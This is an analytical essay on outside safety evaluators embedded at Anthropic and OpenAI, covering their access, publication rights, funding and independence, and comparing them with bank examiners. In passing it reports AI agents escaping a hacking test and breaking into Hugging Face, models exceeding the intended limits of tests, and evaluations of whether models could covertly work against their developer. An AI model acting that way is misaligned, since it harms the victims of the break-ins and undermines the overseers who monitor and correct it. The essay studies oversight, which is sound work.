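On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

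Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

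OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces many of the terms.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on agreeing its scope.
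- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Both sides intend a further eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training runs.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
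| Access | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The models, code and records that each agreed task needs |
| Conversations | Employees may share information freely outside the closed categories | Apollo and Transluce can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Specific questions agreed beforehand |
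| Right to publish | No veto | Independent reports, though OpenAI can ask for delays and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a finding |

The most important difference is scope. METR can write about any risk or incident it sees at Anthropic, but none of the four groups at OpenAI has the job of checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. At OpenAI, METR chooses its own priorities only within one training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

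The limits on conversations with staff are the other weak point. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and says that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

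Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the researchers' former colleagues a reason to be careful about what they share.

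### What redactions can remove

On 5 November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR published a report on the speed of the company's progress. This project was separate from the embedded team. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers must rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

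Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was describing. That is a fair reason, and it would apply to much of what a frontier developer knows. Readers can therefore trust a redacted report only about as much as they trust the evaluator. A British official who has worked with METR may accept one, but a Chinese official has little reason to accept a conclusion without its evidence.

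Disclosure terms have improved a little. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research could not reveal where the company had redacted their public summary. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### Who pays

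METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies, though they give it a large amount of free model use. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the British AI Security Institute, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks clients to pay a fair market price for evaluations and rules out fees that depend on the result. Apollo takes no other grants or investments from clients, and it removes staff with a financial interest from an evaluation. Companies pay their financial auditors in a similar way, and charging clients lets the supply of evaluators grow with demand. But a client who dislikes one report may hire someone else for the next. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when they charged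 banks to rate the banks' mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Its help may make OpenAI's models safer, but another government shouldn't count it as an outside check.

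### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The reasoning is that a big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners have to work on site. Anthropic calls the parallel imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

The biggest difference between national bank examiners and METR is legal power. American law entitles the examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot refuse them. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it, or remove an executive. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR found something alarming, it could publish a report but could not force anyone to act on it.

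METR is better placed to publish its findings than a bank examiner. Examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank is not allowed to disclose the rating they give it, so customers and foreign governments have to trust that the regulator is doing its job. For confidence-building, an evaluator who can publish may therefore be more useful than an examiner who can impose penalties but must keep the findings confidential.

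Banking also shows that legal power doesn't guarantee that supervisors will get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. In 2004, after a scandal over the loyalty of the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington, who had gone to work for the bank, Congress required senior examiners to wait a year before joining a bank they had supervised. AI evaluators need a similar rule, because evaluation organizations and developers hire from the same small group of people.

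The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the AI Office appointed METR, a developer that refused access would risk a fine. METR would then be both an evaluator and part of an enforcement process, which would probably make the developer's employees less candid with it.

### Goodwill, numbers and the duty to warn

A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 in September, although the two had worked together before. Withdrawing access from METR would be more embarrassing, since Anthropic has announced the arrangement publicly and METR could explain what had happened. Developers that signed the White House Accord have also promised to use external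 auditors. But companies choose their own evaluators, so a company could keep that promise by using a less demanding one.

There are also few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that the rest of what they report is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30, so METR could not fill the positions even if it stopped all its other research. Money is less of an obstacle, since METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISI's yearly budget. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it must compete directly with the laboratories for staff.

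A partial check can still be worth having, though Krell is right that a small team will miss things. Evaluators with this kind of access have already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, which the company then narrowed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers can sensibly treat a report from six people as evidence about the areas they examined. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which would help readers do this.

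The published terms cover reports to the public and do not require evaluators to warn a foreign government, or even the victim of a break-in. Confidentiality agreements may prevent them from doing so. A short contract clause could fix this by stating whom evaluators may contact in an emergency and what they may disclose. Developers could accept this more easily than a general right to disclose, because it would cover only facts the victim needs.

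### Could evaluators work for rival countries?

METR has been able to work with competitors OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon by keeping its projects separate. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. Anthropic still withholds its model architecture, partly because evaluators may also work for its rivals. METR has outside experts review its security and tests it at least once a year (METR, 2026). It still had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, but believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

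A Chinese developer would have concerns beyond trade secrets. METR belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency and to California's cybersecurity task force, and it takes money from the British government and the EU. Even if METR's staff were scrupulous, the Chinese government would probably suspect that its findings would reach the US government. Each side would suspect the other's evaluators, as it would foreign inspectors, and export controls could limit what either side's evaluators could see.

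Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so METR has been able to test some from DeepSeek and Alibaba without working inside either company. These tests show what a finished model can do, but not how the company trained it or what its AI agents have done internally.

A better arrangement would be for each country to have its own evaluators inside its own developers, working to the same protocol. The two groups could agree in advance on the questions, the minimum access and the permitted redactions, then exchange conclusions. If one group reported "no serious incidents", the other would know what that meant, including which logs the evaluators had read. Neither government would have to admit the other's experts, but each would still have to believe that the other's evaluators were free to report bad news. Public disputes over redactions, which METR's agreement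 with Anthropic allows, would be some evidence of that.

### The seven questions

These entries are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High, with six people | High within each narrow task |
| Authority | None beyond publishing | None beyond publishing |
| Access | The deepest of any outside body | Moderate, and different for each group |
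| Independence | Good on money, but dependent on Anthropic's invitation | Fair for METR, Apollo and Transluce, low for Goodfire |
| Reach | One developer, though METR has worked with four others | One developer |
| Confidentiality | Good, with a separate team | Good, at some cost to public evidence |
| Continuity | Depends on goodwill | Short pilots, with some extensions planned |

### The 2026 break-ins

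TecnoAndroid reports that many safety researchers, including those at Apollo, believe outside observers stationed permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Such observers might have prevented it, because a team with METR's access at Anthropic could have seen the agents' notes in late May, or the alert of 27 June, and asked a senior manager why the test was still running. But the team itself could not have stopped the test.

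OpenAI's November terms would have given outsiders a smaller chance of noticing the agents' escape from a hacking test. At the time, METR would have been studying a training run and Transluce a set of alignment tests. Apollo's work on internal use comes closest to covering such an event, but it would have depended on which records OpenAI agreed to share.

Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit came in afterwards, initially for two days on site and for six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. The evaluators' report still gave other governments a better account than OpenAI's own, but it fell well short of a full investigation.

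In the Medicare case, METR and Redwood Research finished their summer monitoring pilot at OpenAI on 11 August, and OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. A permanent team with access to incident records could have learned of it weeks before Services Australia did, but would have needed permission to tell the Australian government. A contract could let the evaluator contact the victim if the developer had not done so within, say, three days.

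The same rule should apply to the evaluators, whose tests can go wrong, as a government institute's can. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test.
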